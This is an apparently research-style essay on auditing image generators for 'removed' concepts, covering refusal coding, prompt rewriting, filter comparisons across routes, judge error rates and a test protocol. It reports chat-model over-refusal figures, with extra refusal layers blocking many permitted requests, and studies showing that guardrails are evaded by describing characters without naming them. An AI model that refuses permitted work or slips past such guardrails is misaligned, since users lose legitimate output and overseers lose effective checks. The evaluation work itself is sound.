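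Even when the reason given for a refusal is accurate, it usually concerns what the generator is allowed to do rather than what it is able to do. "I can't create images in the style of a living artist" sounds like an inability but describes a rule. GPT-4o's image generator, like DALL-E 3, could imitate some artists by name when OpenAI added that refusal. The stated reason is worth saving in the log, but it shouldn't determine how the refusal is coded.

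### The 500 prompts from DALL-E 3's trial

OpenAI's test of public figures in DALL-E 3 is a good case for these codes because OpenAI divided the refusals by component. For the 500 prompts from early users, the launch version gave these results:

| Result | Share | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Picture with a public figure | 0.7% | Success |
| Refused by ChatGPT | 33.8% | Chat-model refusal |
| Refused by the image component | 29.0% | Blocked before generation or picture withheld |
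| Picture without a public figure | 36.5% | Silent substitution or poor rendering |

Some of the image component's refusals were output blocks, but OpenAI does not report how many. The generator's rate of producing public figures was therefore between 0.7%, if none of the refused requests would have produced one, and 63.5%, if all of them would have.

The breakdown gives a narrower range for the 66.2% of requests that ChatGPT let through, which ended as successes, refusals by the image component or pictures without a public figure. For these requests, the rate lies between 0.7 / 66.2 and 29.7 / 66.2, or roughly 1% to 45%. This range shouldn't be extended to the requests ChatGPT refused, which were probably more explicit.

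Both upper limits count the 36.5% as cases in which the generator failed to draw a public figure. But in some of these cases, GPT-4 may have silently removed the name of someone the generator could have drawn.

Those cases have to be counted as unknown when estimating the rate for prompts as users typed them. If half of the 36.5% were substitutions, the upper limit would rise from 63.5% to about 82%. If all of them were, it would rise to 100%, so the test would place no upper limit on the generator's rate. The card doesn't give the proportion of substitutions, so 100% is the only safe figure.

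The lower limit also weakens, because the few successes may have come from rewritten prompts. Those successes still show that the launch version's generator could draw at least some public figures. If it had received the prompts as typed, it could have done so anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time.

OpenAI chose the prompts because it had found them likely to produce public figures, which suggests that the early version drew public figures far more often than 0.7% of the time. That makes the added safeguards a more likely explanation for the low rate than a generator that had never learned the faces. It doesn't prove that the weights were unchanged.

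The 0.7% figure is slightly odd, since 0.7% of 500 is 3.5. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI describes this kind of evaluation as measuring the share of public figures among pictures from prompts the system did not refuse. On that base, 0.7% would be between one and two pictures out of about 186, or roughly 0.3% of all the prompts. OpenAI may also have generated several pictures per prompt. Neither possibility changes the ranges much, because the refusals and possible substitutions are much larger.

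### How many refusals were mistakes

A chat-model refusal is also fairly weak evidence that a request broke the rules. OpenAI's March 2025 addendum on GPT-4o image generation describes a test of the service in two configurations. The first had only the system's filters, which block prompts and finished pictures, and the second added chat-model refusals. For each, OpenAI scored how often the system avoided producing a prohibited picture and how often it avoided refusing a permitted request.

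The first set of prompts came from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to make the model misbehave. Adding chat-model refusals raised the safety score from 0.955 to 0.971, and lowered the score for permitted requests from 0.941 to 0.856. Subtracting each score from one gives the error rates, and OpenAI reports the same scores for other sets:

| Test set | Unsafe results: filters only | Unsafe results: with chat refusals | Wrongful refusals: filters only | Wrongful refusals: with chat refusals |
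|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human adversarial testing | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated adversarial testing | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Erotic content, human testing | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| Erotic content, automated testing | 1.0% | 0.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% |

In the first row, the filters alone had a wrongful refusal rate of 5.9%, and adding the chat model raised it by 8.5 percentage points to 14.4%. The chat model was therefore responsible for at least 59% of the full system's wrongful refusals. Its share could be higher, because it acts first and may also have refused some permitted requests that the filters would have blocked.

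The claim that the chat model caused most wrongful refusals holds only for that row. By the same calculation, the chat model's minimum share was 41% in automated testing and about 43% in the real-world scenarios, where the rates are so small that rounding matters. For erotic content, it was 24% and 11%. In those tests, the filters alone would have produced most of the wrongful refusals, although the chat model may have refused many of the same prompts first.

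*Fun with GPT-4o Image Generation* objects that the extra layer added little safety and a lot of annoyance, and suggests that the chat model mostly duplicates the filters' work. The first complaint fits the adversarial rows. The second is harder to check because OpenAI did not report a run with chat-model refusals and no filters, which readers would need to calculate how much the two overlap.

Wrongful refusals were about twenty times as common in human adversarial testing as in the real-world scenarios. A removal test is much more like the adversarial set, since the tester repeatedly requests content near the edge of what the service permits. The service will probably refuse many requests that OpenAI's own policy allows. Each refusal also adds to the unknown group. On the human adversarial set, putting the chat model in front of the filters would have widened the range for permitted requests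 by 8.5 percentage points, even though the generator was the same.

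## Reading a success

Suppose a company claims to have removed an illustrator's style from its generator's weights, and after dozens of refusals one request returns a picture that looks like her work. That one picture can refute the claim, but only if the weights supplied the style. The style could also have come from an uploaded drawing, a web page or the prompt rewriter's description, or the judge could have wrongly decided that the picture matches her style.

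### Where else the content could have come from

An uploaded reference picture is the easiest explanation for a success to check. If a user uploads three of the illustrator's drawings and asks for a fourth, the generator can copy her colours and lines from the uploads. *DiffSim* (2024), a paper on measuring visual similarity, mentions two kinds of tool that do something like this. One trains a small add-on from a few pictures in the style, and the other extracts the style directly from a picture. Neither requires the generator to have already learned the style. An earlier picture in the same conversation can also act as a reference, so starting a new conversation for every request is safer.

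The strict definition of removal covers every input, so a generator that copies an uploaded drawing technically fails it. Nearly any generator that accepts pictures would fail the same way, so we can infer little from this failure about what a particular generator has learned.

Web search is harder to rule out, because in thinking mode an online article describing the illustrator's work could influence the picture. OpenAI does not specify in its Images 2.0 card whether the generator can also receive pictures found online. Testing in instant mode avoids this problem.

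On Bing Image Creator, the picture may even be a stored one from before the company changed the generator.

The rewriter is the most awkward explanation because prompts normally pass through it. It might replace the illustrator's name with a description of soft watercolour, thin ink lines and large empty skies. A generator that has learned from other watercolours, ink drawings and skies can combine these features without having trained on her work. The tester therefore needs to estimate roughly how much of a recognisable picture came from the rewritten prompt and how much from the model's weights. Researchers have measured this mostly for cartoon characters, which are much easier to recognise than styles.

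### Characters drawn without their names

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, tested 50 well-known characters, including Mario, Batman and Elsa. They worked mainly with open generators, so they controlled the exact prompt and no company filter interfered. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, judged whether each result showed a recognisable character. These are their results for one open generator, Playground v2.5:

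| Prompt | Characters detected, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The character's name | About 30 |
| 20 keywords, without the name | 28 |
| A 60-word description, without the name | 21 to 24 |
| 5 keywords, without the name | About 20 |
| The name, after rewriting by GPT-4 | About 14 |
| The name with one letter replaced | 8 |
| The name with three letters replaced | 1 |

The weights were the same in every row. He and colleagues chose the five keywords that appeared most often with each character's name in the captions of LAION, a large public collection of pictures. Five words can't describe a costume in much detail, so most of what made those characters recognisable must have come from the weights. The two words "videogame, plumber" were enough to produce a recognisable Mario.

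For the rewriting row, He and colleagues gave GPT-4 instructions, adapted from ones users had extracted from ChatGPT, to describe a different character in place of the copyrighted one. Rewriting alone cut the number of detected characters by about 53%. Someone who saw only the pictures might have thought that the generator could no longer draw about half of the characters.

The other half survived, partly because the rewritten prompts still contained strong clues. Prompts that produced the character contained an average of 0.67 of its five top keywords, compared with 0.39 for prompts that didn't. The rewritten prompt for Mario described a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls. A generator that had never learned Mario might draw something very like him from that description.

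He et al. also tried DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT. It blocked prompts containing characters' names, but some descriptions of 60 words got through and produced close likenesses. They give examples but no success rate.

*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for closed services. In March 2026, Hoag and colleagues sent 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and logos to 14 generators, 11 of them closed. An automated judge found recognisable content in about 50% of attempts when the prompt contained the subject's name, and in 27% to 28% when it only described the subject's appearance. 60-word descriptions of superheroes and villains succeeded 39% of the time on DALL-E 3. They used default settings, which for DALL-E 3 included prompt rewriting by GPT-4, so the rewriting may have added or removed clues.

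Famous subjects appeared 1.7 times as often as less famous ones. This suggests that the weights contributed something, since fame should matter much less if the generators were only assembling the parts named in the prompt. The evidence is weak, though, because the judge also recognises famous subjects more easily, as Hoag and colleagues point out.

### When a judge mistakes a resemblance

All of these rates depend on the judge. Hoag and colleagues tested their judge on 14,809 labelled pictures, and it classified 67.7% of them correctly. This accuracy and the reported F1 of 71.3% together imply that the judge flagged about 86% of the pictures that showed the intended subject and about 48% of those that didn't. Some of the flags in the second group may have been correct, because the labels covered only the intended subject while the judge looked for any character, celebrity or logo.

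The 48% false-alarm rate doesn't apply to the main experiment, where the judge flagged fewer than a third of the pictures made from descriptions. A judge's false-alarm rate depends heavily on the pictures, so a tester has to measure it on pictures like the ones in the test.

Deliberate lookalikes are the hardest case. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) describes a test with 200 pictures for each of five characters, many of them lookalikes. GPT-4o, given no examples, flagged every real Batman, but only 37% of the pictures it flagged as Batman were real. The set had roughly two lookalikes for every real Batman, so GPT-4o must have wrongly flagged nearly nine out of ten of them.

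Naming the character in the question can make the judge less accurate. He and colleagues compared GPT-4V with the majority view of six human judges on 200 pictures. GPT-4V agreed with the majority on 82.5% of pictures when asked whether they showed any copyrighted character, but on only 69% when the question named the character. It is therefore better to ask the judge which character a picture shows, if any, than to ask whether it shows Mario.

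A tester can mix lookalikes into the test to find out whether a judge is responding to general resemblance. *InGuard* (2026), a paper on safeguards for image generators, includes prompts for this purpose, such as "a round blue robot animal without ears" as a stand-in for the cartoon robot cat Doraemon. It also uses other characters from the same series. If the judge accepts many of these, its positive verdicts on the test pictures are weak evidence.

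### The argument from a success to the weights

A finished picture depends on three things:

picture = G(inputs, noise, weights)

Here G is the generator and the inputs are all the text and pictures it receives. The random noise contains no information about Mario. If a picture matches Mario in more ways than chance can explain, the match must have come from the inputs or the weights. The full argument has four premises:

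1. The picture shows the concept, according to judges whose false-alarm rate the tester has measured.
2. The generator under test made the picture.
3. The picture has distinctive details that appear in none of the text or pictures supplied to the generator.
4. A generator that had never learned the concept would be very unlikely to produce those details together.

If all four are true, the weights hold the concept, or at least enough of it to reproduce those details.

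The chance of a coincidence depends on the details. If a picture has four details that the prompt doesn't mention, and an ignorant generator would add each one independently a tenth of the time, it would add all four once in 10,000 pictures. A coincidence is more likely when the details usually go together, such as overalls and a tool belt.

A coincidental match also becomes more likely with more attempts. A tester who makes 1,000 pictures has about a 10% chance of seeing that one-in-10,000 coincidence at least once, so they should report all 1,000 along with the best match.

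When the details don't appear, we can't similarly conclude that the weights lack them, because the prompt may have failed to bring them out. When He and colleagues replaced three letters in the characters' names, Playground v2.5 drew only 1 character out of 50, although its weights plainly held about 30 and no filter or hidden rewriter was involved. No number of failures can rule out every prompt. A well-documented success still stands however many failures follow, because a generator that can draw Mario will often draw something else.

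### A famous character from a generic description

When Playground v2.5 draws Mario from "videogame, plumber", the premises are easy to check because the researchers ran the generator themselves and supplied only those words. If the picture shows a moustached man in white gloves, blue overalls with yellow buttons, and a red cap with an M on it, the generator's weights must hold Mario. The prompt mentions none of these details, and real plumbers don't usually wear white gloves or caps with an initial. This doesn't show that Nintendo's own pictures were in the training data, since the generator could have learned Mario from fan art.

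The same picture is weaker evidence when it comes from GPT-4's rewritten prompt, because that prompt already mentions the cap, the moustache and most of the colours. The argument then rests on the M, the gloves, the buttons and the shape of the face, which may still be enough. But a tester who can't see the prompt delivered to the generator doesn't know which details to discount.

Mistakes in a description can help show whether a detail in the picture came from the prompt or from the generator's weights. In Hoag and colleagues' test, a language model described the Apple logo with the bite on the left, when it is really on the right. If a generator given that description keeps drawing the bite on the right, the correct position can only have come from the weights. One picture would prove little, because generators often confuse left and right. A tester could plant several such errors in a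 description, check that the rewriter hasn't corrected them, and then count how often the picture has the true detail.

OpenAI reported that the early DALL-E 3 sometimes drew real public figures for abstract prompts such as "a famous pop-star", which fits the same argument. Faces are especially good evidence because they are so hard to describe in words. A sentence about blue eyes and a strong jaw fits thousands of people, and Hoag and colleagues found that descriptions of celebrities produced a recognisable person in only 7% to 8% of attempts. Even if GPT-4 had expanded "a famous pop-star" into a paragraph, it could hardly have specified one singer's face without naming her, so a true likeness would have had to come from DALL-E 3's weights.

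The resemblance could be due to chance. The prompt doesn't say which pop star, so a resemblance to any of several hundred singers would count as a success, and a chance match with one of them is fairly likely. The evidence would be much stronger if the same singer's face kept appearing. OpenAI does not report whether it did, although it had access to far more pictures and prompts than an outsider would.

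### How testers score an artist's style

Artists' styles are harder to judge than characters because they have fewer details that a judge can simply tick off. Researchers often use a score called CSD (Contrastive Style Descriptors), from *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024). A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and its training pushes pictures with the same style label, such as the same artist, towards similar lists. The similarity of pictures a and b is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

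similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. To score a generated picture, researchers usually average its similarity to a set of the artist's real works.

*When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (Frochte, 2026) checked this score on 1,799 artworks by 91 artists. For 23 of the artists, their own works were typically less similar to one another than to the works of some other artist. Delacroix's paintings, for example, had a median similarity of 0.37 to one another and 0.46 to Goya's. For most of the 23, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, but the number of such artists stayed between 16 and 28 when Frochte resampled the works.

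In deciding whether two works were by the same artist, the score had an equal error rate of about 20%. At the cut-off where both errors are equally common, it accepts about 20% of pairs by different artists and rejects about 20% of pairs by the same artist. A match therefore multiplies the odds of a shared artist by about 4 (0.80 / 0.20), which is modest. A match is weaker evidence when the rival artist has a similar style. The chance that a same-artist pair outscores a different-artist pair was about 0.88 with randomly chosen rivals, but roughly 0.7 when Frochte used each artist's closest rival.

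The score can also match a generated picture to the wrong artist. Frochte gave an open generator extra training on the work of the Japanese painter Kawanabe Kyōsai, then compared its pictures with real works by Kyōsai and by Sharaku, a Japanese printmaker. Only 7 of 60 pictures scored closer to Kyōsai than to Sharaku. Someone testing for Sharaku's style could have counted most of the other 53 as successes. Correcting for crowded regions of the score raised the number closer to Kyōsai from 7 to 47, but hardly helped with two other artists.

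Part of the difficulty is that artists share so much with their movements. Ashton (2026), in *Style or Signature?*, used similar lists of numbers to sort paintings into four movements by comparing them with labelled works. When the comparison set contained nothing else by the same painter, accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.0% for Impressionist paintings, but from 71.3% to 51.3% for Surrealist ones. An Impressionist's pictures may therefore be hard to tell from a competent imitation of Impressionism in general.

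Asking a vision-language model for a rating isn't obviously better. *StyleJudge* (2026) reports that one such model's ratings of pictures redrawn in a given style had almost no correlation with human ratings (0.019). A model trained for the task reached about 0.37 within a style. People who know the artist's work are probably still the best judges, preferably picking the artist from a line-up that includes several similar ones.

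### An obscure artist's style after a rewrite

Suppose the rewriter replaced the illustrator's name with "whimsical, muted and intricate", "modern picture-book art" and "watercolour", and two of three judges took the result for her work. The second premise is true because the generator made the picture, but the other three are doubtful.

The judges may have recognised modern picture-book art in general. The muted colours and the watercolour came from the prompt. The remaining resemblance might be a half-empty page or an odd way of drawing hands, and many picture-book artists leave half the page empty. The picture could count against a promise that the service never returns work resembling hers. It also shows that the right words can produce her style, which the strictest claim about the weights rules out. It doesn't show that the generator learned anything from her drawings, and no developer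 could remove its ability to follow that description without making it worse at watercolours in general.

For comparison, the tester could send the same delivered prompt to an open generator released before the illustrator published anything. If judges mistake its pictures for hers about as often as they do the closed generator's, the description in the prompt explains the resemblance. If they almost never do, the closed generator is contributing something beyond the description, although it may just be better at watercolour.

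A more direct approach is to add her name to the description in some prompts and an invented name in others. If her name reaches the generator, the tester can see whether it adds habits that the description leaves out. Even then, the name may add little more than the style of a movement. When Frochte named the American landscape painter Church in prompts, Church was the closest of the 91 artists for only 26% of the pictures.

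### How far a success can be attributed

It may seem that this contradicts the warning that an outsider can't safely credit a picture to the generator's weights. It does qualify it. An outsider can sometimes show that the weights hold a concept, but has to document the conditions:

- the full delivered prompt and every input picture, or a detail such as a face that text could hardly have supplied
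- a new conversation, with web search and thinking mode off
- the model name, the date and the total number of attempts
- a list of distinctive details, written before the test
- the judges' results on lookalikes, without knowing which pictures were which

With the GPT Image models, the tool route works better for this than the direct route because a tester can search the returned prompt for each detail on the list.

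Even a fully documented success shows only that the generator can produce the concept. It doesn't show how often the generator would do so without filters, or explain any of the refusals in the same log. A single picture could also make a company fail the test when it has greatly weakened a concept but not eliminated it, so a claim of reduction needs a different test from a claim of removal.

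## Comparing routes to the same generator

Developers can reach gpt-image-2 through two of OpenAI's APIs and through Azure, and ChatGPT users reach what is presumably the same generator. The rewriters and filters around it vary by route. If a tester sends the same requests by two routes that share a generator and gets clearly different results, the generator's weights can't explain the difference. If the routes differ in only one rewriter or filter, that is the likely cause. This is the strongest design available to an outsider because it comes close to switching that rewriter or filter off.

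If an illustrator's style appears through one route but not another, something outside the weights is suppressing it. If it appears through neither, the generator may lack the style, or both routes may filter it out.

Every comparison of this kind assumes that both routes use the same generator and that nobody changed an undisclosed filter on either route during the test. An outsider can make these assumptions more plausible but can't confirm them.

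### With and without a chat model

A tester can select the same OpenAI generator, such as gpt-image-2.5-sunburst, in the direct Image API and in the image tool that a chat model calls in the Responses API. If the name refers to the same weights in both places, most of any difference in results should come from the chat model, which can refuse or rewrite a request. On both routes, the API can report the stage at which a block occurred, so the tester can code refusals the same way.

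The tester can separate the effect of rewriting from that of refusing by sending each revised_prompt from the tool route through the Image API. If those pictures also lack the style, the new wording is probably the reason. If the style appears even though the text is the same, the routes differ in some other way, such as an extra filter or a different generator. This check covers only the requests that produced a picture.

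A tester can also keep the tool route and change the chat model. OpenAI's guide indicates that GPT-5 and newer models should support the image tool, so the tester can send the same requests to one named generator through two different chat models. A large difference between the results would suggest that the chat models caused it, and both sets of results would include the delivered prompts.

The other settings have to match as well. Size, quality and background each have an "auto" option, which lets the model choose them according to the prompt. A rewritten prompt could then change the quality of the picture as well as its content, so the tester should choose fixed values. The tester should also avoid editing with a mask, which marks the part of a picture to change, because OpenAI sends the model additional instructions with it, even on the direct route.

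ChatGPT is a poor comparison for the direct route because it adds account-based safeguards, may add thinking mode, and isn't clearly matched to either API model. In *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT*, OpenAI announced one new version for ChatGPT but two for the API. It described Flare as having "the same quality, editing, and speed improvements" and Sunburst as adding precision. This weakly suggests that ChatGPT's generator is closer to Flare, but it isn't enough to base a test on. Images 2.6 also has two API models, according to Mediasat.

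### Moderation settings

OpenAI documents a moderation setting with two values for its GPT Image models. The default, "auto", applies standard filtering meant to limit some categories of potentially age-inappropriate content, while "low" is less restrictive. Comparing the two is appealing because the route, model name and typed prompt stay the same, and the tester can alternate between the settings within a minute.

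The comparison can also narrow the range for the generator's rate. Under the same assumptions as before, each setting gives a range from S, the share of requests that show the concept, to S plus B, the share refused. The generator's rate, g, has to lie in both ranges:

max(S_auto, S_low) ≤ g ≤ min(S_auto + B_auto, S_low + B_low)

Suppose the default setting shows the concept in 2% of requests and refuses 40%, while the low setting shows it in 9% and refuses 15%. The default alone gives a range of 2% to 42%, and the low setting narrows it to 9% to 24%. If there were a gap between the two ranges too large for sampling error to explain, at least one of the assumptions would have to be false.

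The "low" setting still filters some content, and OpenAI doesn't specify which filters it relaxes or by how much. If a result stays the same, the relevant filter may not have changed. The setting may have no effect on tests of an artist's style, since a style isn't age-inappropriate. It suits mild subjects near the edge of the standard filter, such as a staged sword fight.

*API Issue*, a 2026 forum report, describes a developer's API request that failed at low moderation, although ChatGPT produced a picture from the same prompt. The less restrictive setting therefore seemed to give the stricter result. The prompt described a television aerobics class with presenters in gothic make-up. According to the error message, the request was blocked at the output stage under the category "sexual".

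This anecdote is at most a reason to run a proper comparison, because several explanations fit it. ChatGPT may have rewritten the prompt, its output filter may have been more lenient, or it may have been using a different generator. Chance could also have contributed. Another user in the discussion reported the same trouble with ordinary requests, while a third, who uses only the API, had not experienced it.

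The developer also says the API sometimes returns fewer pictures than requested, with no error. A tester who requests several pictures at a time could therefore fail to log some blocks. Requesting one picture at a time avoids this.

### Other hosts and dated versions

The same model can also be compared across hosting companies. Microsoft's deployment of GPT-image-2 combines OpenAI's image safety measures with Azure AI Content Safety, a separate set of filters and classifiers. If Microsoft only added its filters to OpenAI's, Azure should show a sensitive concept no more often than OpenAI's API does. A lower rate on Azure would point to the extra filters. A higher rate would suggest that Microsoft had left out or loosened one of OpenAI's filters, or that the two companies were running different versions of the generator.

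Dated model versions help to keep the generator fixed over time. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-Image-2*, lists a snapshot named gpt-image-2-2026-04-21 next to the plain name gpt-image-2. OpenAI offers snapshots to keep a model's performance and behaviour consistent, but the page makes no such promise about the filters. Snapshots can therefore help testers detect filter changes. If a snapshot's results shift from one month to the next, and OpenAI has kept its promise, the cause is probably something around the generator.

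Testers can also check their method by comparing gpt-image-2 with the April snapshot. While the plain name points to that snapshot, both should give the same results, apart from chance. A large gap means that either the plain name now points to another version or something is wrong with the method.

Comparing an old version with a new one is the obvious way to check a company's claim that it has just removed something, but the results are the hardest to interpret. OpenAI built the safeguards for Images 2.5 on those for 2.0, added others, and expanded its monitoring. If a style appears in 2.0 but not in 2.5, it may be gone from the weights, or a new safeguard may be hiding it.

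| Comparison | What it isolates, if the assumptions hold | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Image API and Responses API | The chat model's refusals and rewriting | The same filters run on both routes |
| Two chat models with one image tool | Differences between the chat models | The filters treat both chat models' requests alike |
| "Auto" and "low" moderation | The part of the filtering that the setting controls | The setting affects the filter that matters for this concept |
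| OpenAI's API and Azure | Microsoft's additional filters | Both companies run the same version of the generator |
| One snapshot on two dates | Changes around the generator | The snapshot's weights stay fixed |
| An old version and a new one | Nothing by itself | The filters stayed the same |

### When filters change during a test

A filter can change during an experiment. Jahani and colleagues ran their prompt-rewriting experiment in December 2023 and generated pictures from the saved prompts again in March and June 2024. In between, OpenAI updated its content filters, and 371 of 18,990 prompts that had worked in December now returned no pictures or fewer than requested. The paper reports this share as 1.8%, but the counts give 2.0%.

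Those prompts described ordinary stock pictures. An update could easily affect a larger share of prompts that name a living artist or ask for borderline content. Even two percentage points would matter for a rare concept. If a service showed a style in 2% of requests one month and 0% the next, a filter update of that size could account for the whole drop.

Jahani and colleagues dealt with this by rerunning the prompts on both the old and the new model during the same period, instead of comparing new pictures from one with stored pictures from the other. The same principle applies to routes. Suppose two routes each return a style in 20% of requests before a filter update and 10% after it. A tester who finishes one route before the update and starts the other afterwards will measure 20% on the first and 10% on the second, and will probably attribute the difference to the route. A tester who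 alternates between them will measure about 15% on both, and can then use timestamps to find when the rate fell.

They also resubmitted blocked prompts up to 50 times to get ten pictures, and excluded 305 prompts that still produced fewer than ten. This was reasonable for a study of picture quality, but in a removal test it would hide many of the refusals that need to be counted.

### Grok's limits in January 2026

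Services can also change quickly under public pressure. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, can edit photographs and has an account on Musk's social network X. The German news report *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) said on 7 January that Grok was still producing sexualised images of prominent women and minors, and that Musk faced possible legal consequences.

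About a week later, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Thubron (2026), in *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people*, reports that this applied to all users, including paying ones. X said it would also block such pictures altogether in regions where they are illegal, and it limited making any pictures through the Grok account to subscribers. An earlier restriction had stopped only free users who made requests in public replies, while the desktop site and the apps still offered editing.

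Reuters then tested the service twice, according to its report, which NDTV published as *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent*. Nine reporters submitted photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed. Grok produced sexualised pictures in 45 of 55 cases (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and in 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. Reuters could not determine whether the drop came from a change to the model, a change of policy or randomness.

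Chance could plausibly explain the drop. If the requests were independent and the real rate hadn't changed, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −3 to 32 percentage points. Both calculations also assume that the two batches of prompts were equally demanding.

After the announcement, Grok's public account no longer produced sexualised images in such large numbers, but the chatbot continued to make them. If both used the same generator, X had restricted the public account without removing the generator's ability to make these images.

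The speed of the change also suggests that a filter changed rather than the model's weights, since filters are usually quicker to change, but it doesn't prove it. A short round of extra training can take only days, and a company may have been preparing a new model for months before the outcry. X could also have moved the public account to a different generator. Neither X nor xAI answered Reuters' questions about what had changed. The terms of the limits are better evidence than their timing, because a developer probably wouldn't train a shared generator to apply rules that depend on the user's country or subscription.

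Reuters also tried the same or nearly the same prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all of them declined. This was a useful check on what the services would do, but the chat model, the filters and the generator all changed together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

### The test protocol

A protocol for comparing routes has to keep testers from mistaking chance, filter changes or their own expectations for a difference between the routes. The protocol here uses only documented settings, and its test concept is an artist's style.

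1. Write down the claim, the routes, the number of requests and the rule for judging a picture before sending anything.
2. Choose a control artist who matches the illustrator in medium, fame and how easily people recognise the work. Both should be living or both dead, because a rule such as OpenAI's for living artists would otherwise affect only one of them.
3. Add an invented name as a second control. The share of those pictures that judges mistake for the illustrator's work gives their false-alarm rate.
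4. Write a set of ordinary prompts and use each with all three names, changing nothing else.
5. Fix the exact model name, size and quality on every route, and the complexity setting where there is one. Use a new conversation for each request, with web search off.
6. Send one request at a time, in random order, so that names and routes are mixed throughout the test.
7. Save the time, the request ID, the delivered prompt where the service returns it, and the response code. Resend only after technical errors.
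8. Remove the names and routes from the pictures before the judges see them.
9. Repeat part of the test on another day, with the same prompts, to see whether the service has changed.

Informal tests usually make too few requests. *Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for auditing image generators, describes interviews with five people who had auditing experience. They most commonly looked at about ten pictures at once, although one had made around 30 for each of ten occupations. If a generator draws a style 10% of the time, ten pictures will miss it completely 35% of the time, and 30 pictures will miss it about 4% of the time. To compare two routes, a tester needs about 200 requests per route for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 10%, at the usual 5% significance level.

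This figure assumes independent requests, but pictures from the same prompt tend to resemble one another. If a tester repeats each prompt m times, and results from the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, then n requests are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, 20 prompts sent ten times each are worth about 105 independent requests, while four prompts sent 50 times each are worth only about 34. It is therefore better to write more prompts than to repeat a few of them many times. A few repeats of each prompt are still useful, since results vary from one request to the next.

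Sending 200 requests for each combination of three names and two routes makes 1,200 requests in total. OpenAI's lowest paid tier allows 20 gpt-image-2 pictures a minute, so the test could take as little as an hour. At OpenAI's listed prices for square pictures, the test would cost about $7 at low quality or about $250 at high quality, plus the cost of the text and the chat model. Finishing quickly leaves less time for a filter to change, but it shows how the service behaves during only one hour, so the last step matters.

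### A trial run where the answer is known

A tester can check whether the protocol works by first trying it on a pipeline whose contents are known. Huang and colleagues ran their trial audits on Stable Diffusion 3, a generator with public weights. A removal tester could take a similar generator and add a language model to rewrite prompts, along with filters for inputs and outputs.

The trial also needs a style that one copy of the generator has and another lacks. An artist could volunteer some unpublished drawings, and the tester could train them into one copy under an invented name. The untrained copy would then lack any link between that name and the style. A colleague would build several pipelines from the two copies and hide from the tester which was which:

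| Does the generator have the style? | Filters | Verdict the tester should reach |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | The style is present |
| Yes | An output filter that misses some pictures and reports its blocks | The style is present, at a rate within some range |
| Yes | A near-perfect output filter that silently draws again | Cannot tell |
| No | None | Cannot tell |

The last two rows have the same verdict because the tester can't tell the two pipelines apart, as with the erased and filtered services described earlier. A tester who confidently reported removal for the last pipeline would be right only by luck.

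The colleague could also tighten a filter halfway through one run without telling the tester. If the tester attributes the resulting drop to a route or a name, the test needs a better request order or better timestamps. Adding a copy that had the style before going through an erasure method would make the trial more like a test of a real removal claim.

A protocol that works in the trial could still fail on a commercial service, which may have better filters and a more active rewriter. But if it gives wrong results on the trial's simple pipeline, it has little chance on a more complicated one.

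### A worked test of an artist's style

The numbers in this example are invented. A company announces that its generator no longer responds to an illustrator's name, and she asks a tester to check. The tester writes 20 prompts for everyday scenes, such as a fox crossing a frozen pond, and sends each one ten times for every combination of name and route. The control is a living illustrator of similar fame who also works in watercolour, and whose style the company doesn't claim to have removed. The judges look for the control artist's style in pictures made from prompts that name him, and for the illustrator's style in all the others.

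| Name in the prompt | Route | Style present | Style absent | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The illustrator | Direct | 52 | 138 | 10 |
| The illustrator | Chat model | 8 | 112 | 80 |
| The control artist | Direct | 60 | 136 | 4 |
| The control artist | Chat model | 56 | 134 | 10 |
| An invented name | Direct | 6 | 192 | 2 |
| An invented name | Chat model | 5 | 190 | 5 |

On the chat route, the illustrator's name produced her style in 4% of requests, hardly more than the invented name did. On the direct route, her name produced it in 26% of requests, against 3% for the invented name. Anyone who had used only the chat route might have concluded that the company had removed her style.

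The gap between the routes is 22 percentage points for the illustrator and 2 for the control artist, so the chat model doesn't simply make every style harder to reproduce. The two gaps differ by 20 points. With a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same prompt, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 5 to 35 points.

Refusals and rewriting seem to contribute about equally to the difference between the routes. At the direct route's rate of 26%, the 80 refused requests would have produced about 21 pictures in her style, and the other 120 would have produced about 31 instead of 8. Her name remained in only 12 of the 120 delivered prompts, and 3 of those 12 pictures showed her style. In the other 108 prompts, a description replaced her name, and 5 of the pictures showed her style.

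The tester then sends the 120 delivered prompts through the direct route, where 9 of the pictures show her style, close to the original 8. Similar results are expected if the two routes share a generator. The replay also makes it less likely that a hidden rewriter on the direct route had replaced her name with a description, because the descriptions that the tester can see rarely produce her style.

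A low rate on the direct route would have been much harder to interpret. If her name had produced her style in 6 of 200 requests, the same as the invented name, with 10 refusals, the generator's rate would have been at most 8% under the usual assumptions. Either removal by name or a silent filter on both routes would explain that result.

The tester has no measurements from before the announcement. The company might have reduced the generator's response to her name from 60% to 26%, or it might have left the weights alone. The tester can't tell which from the control artist's 30%, because the two artists' rates may never have been the same.

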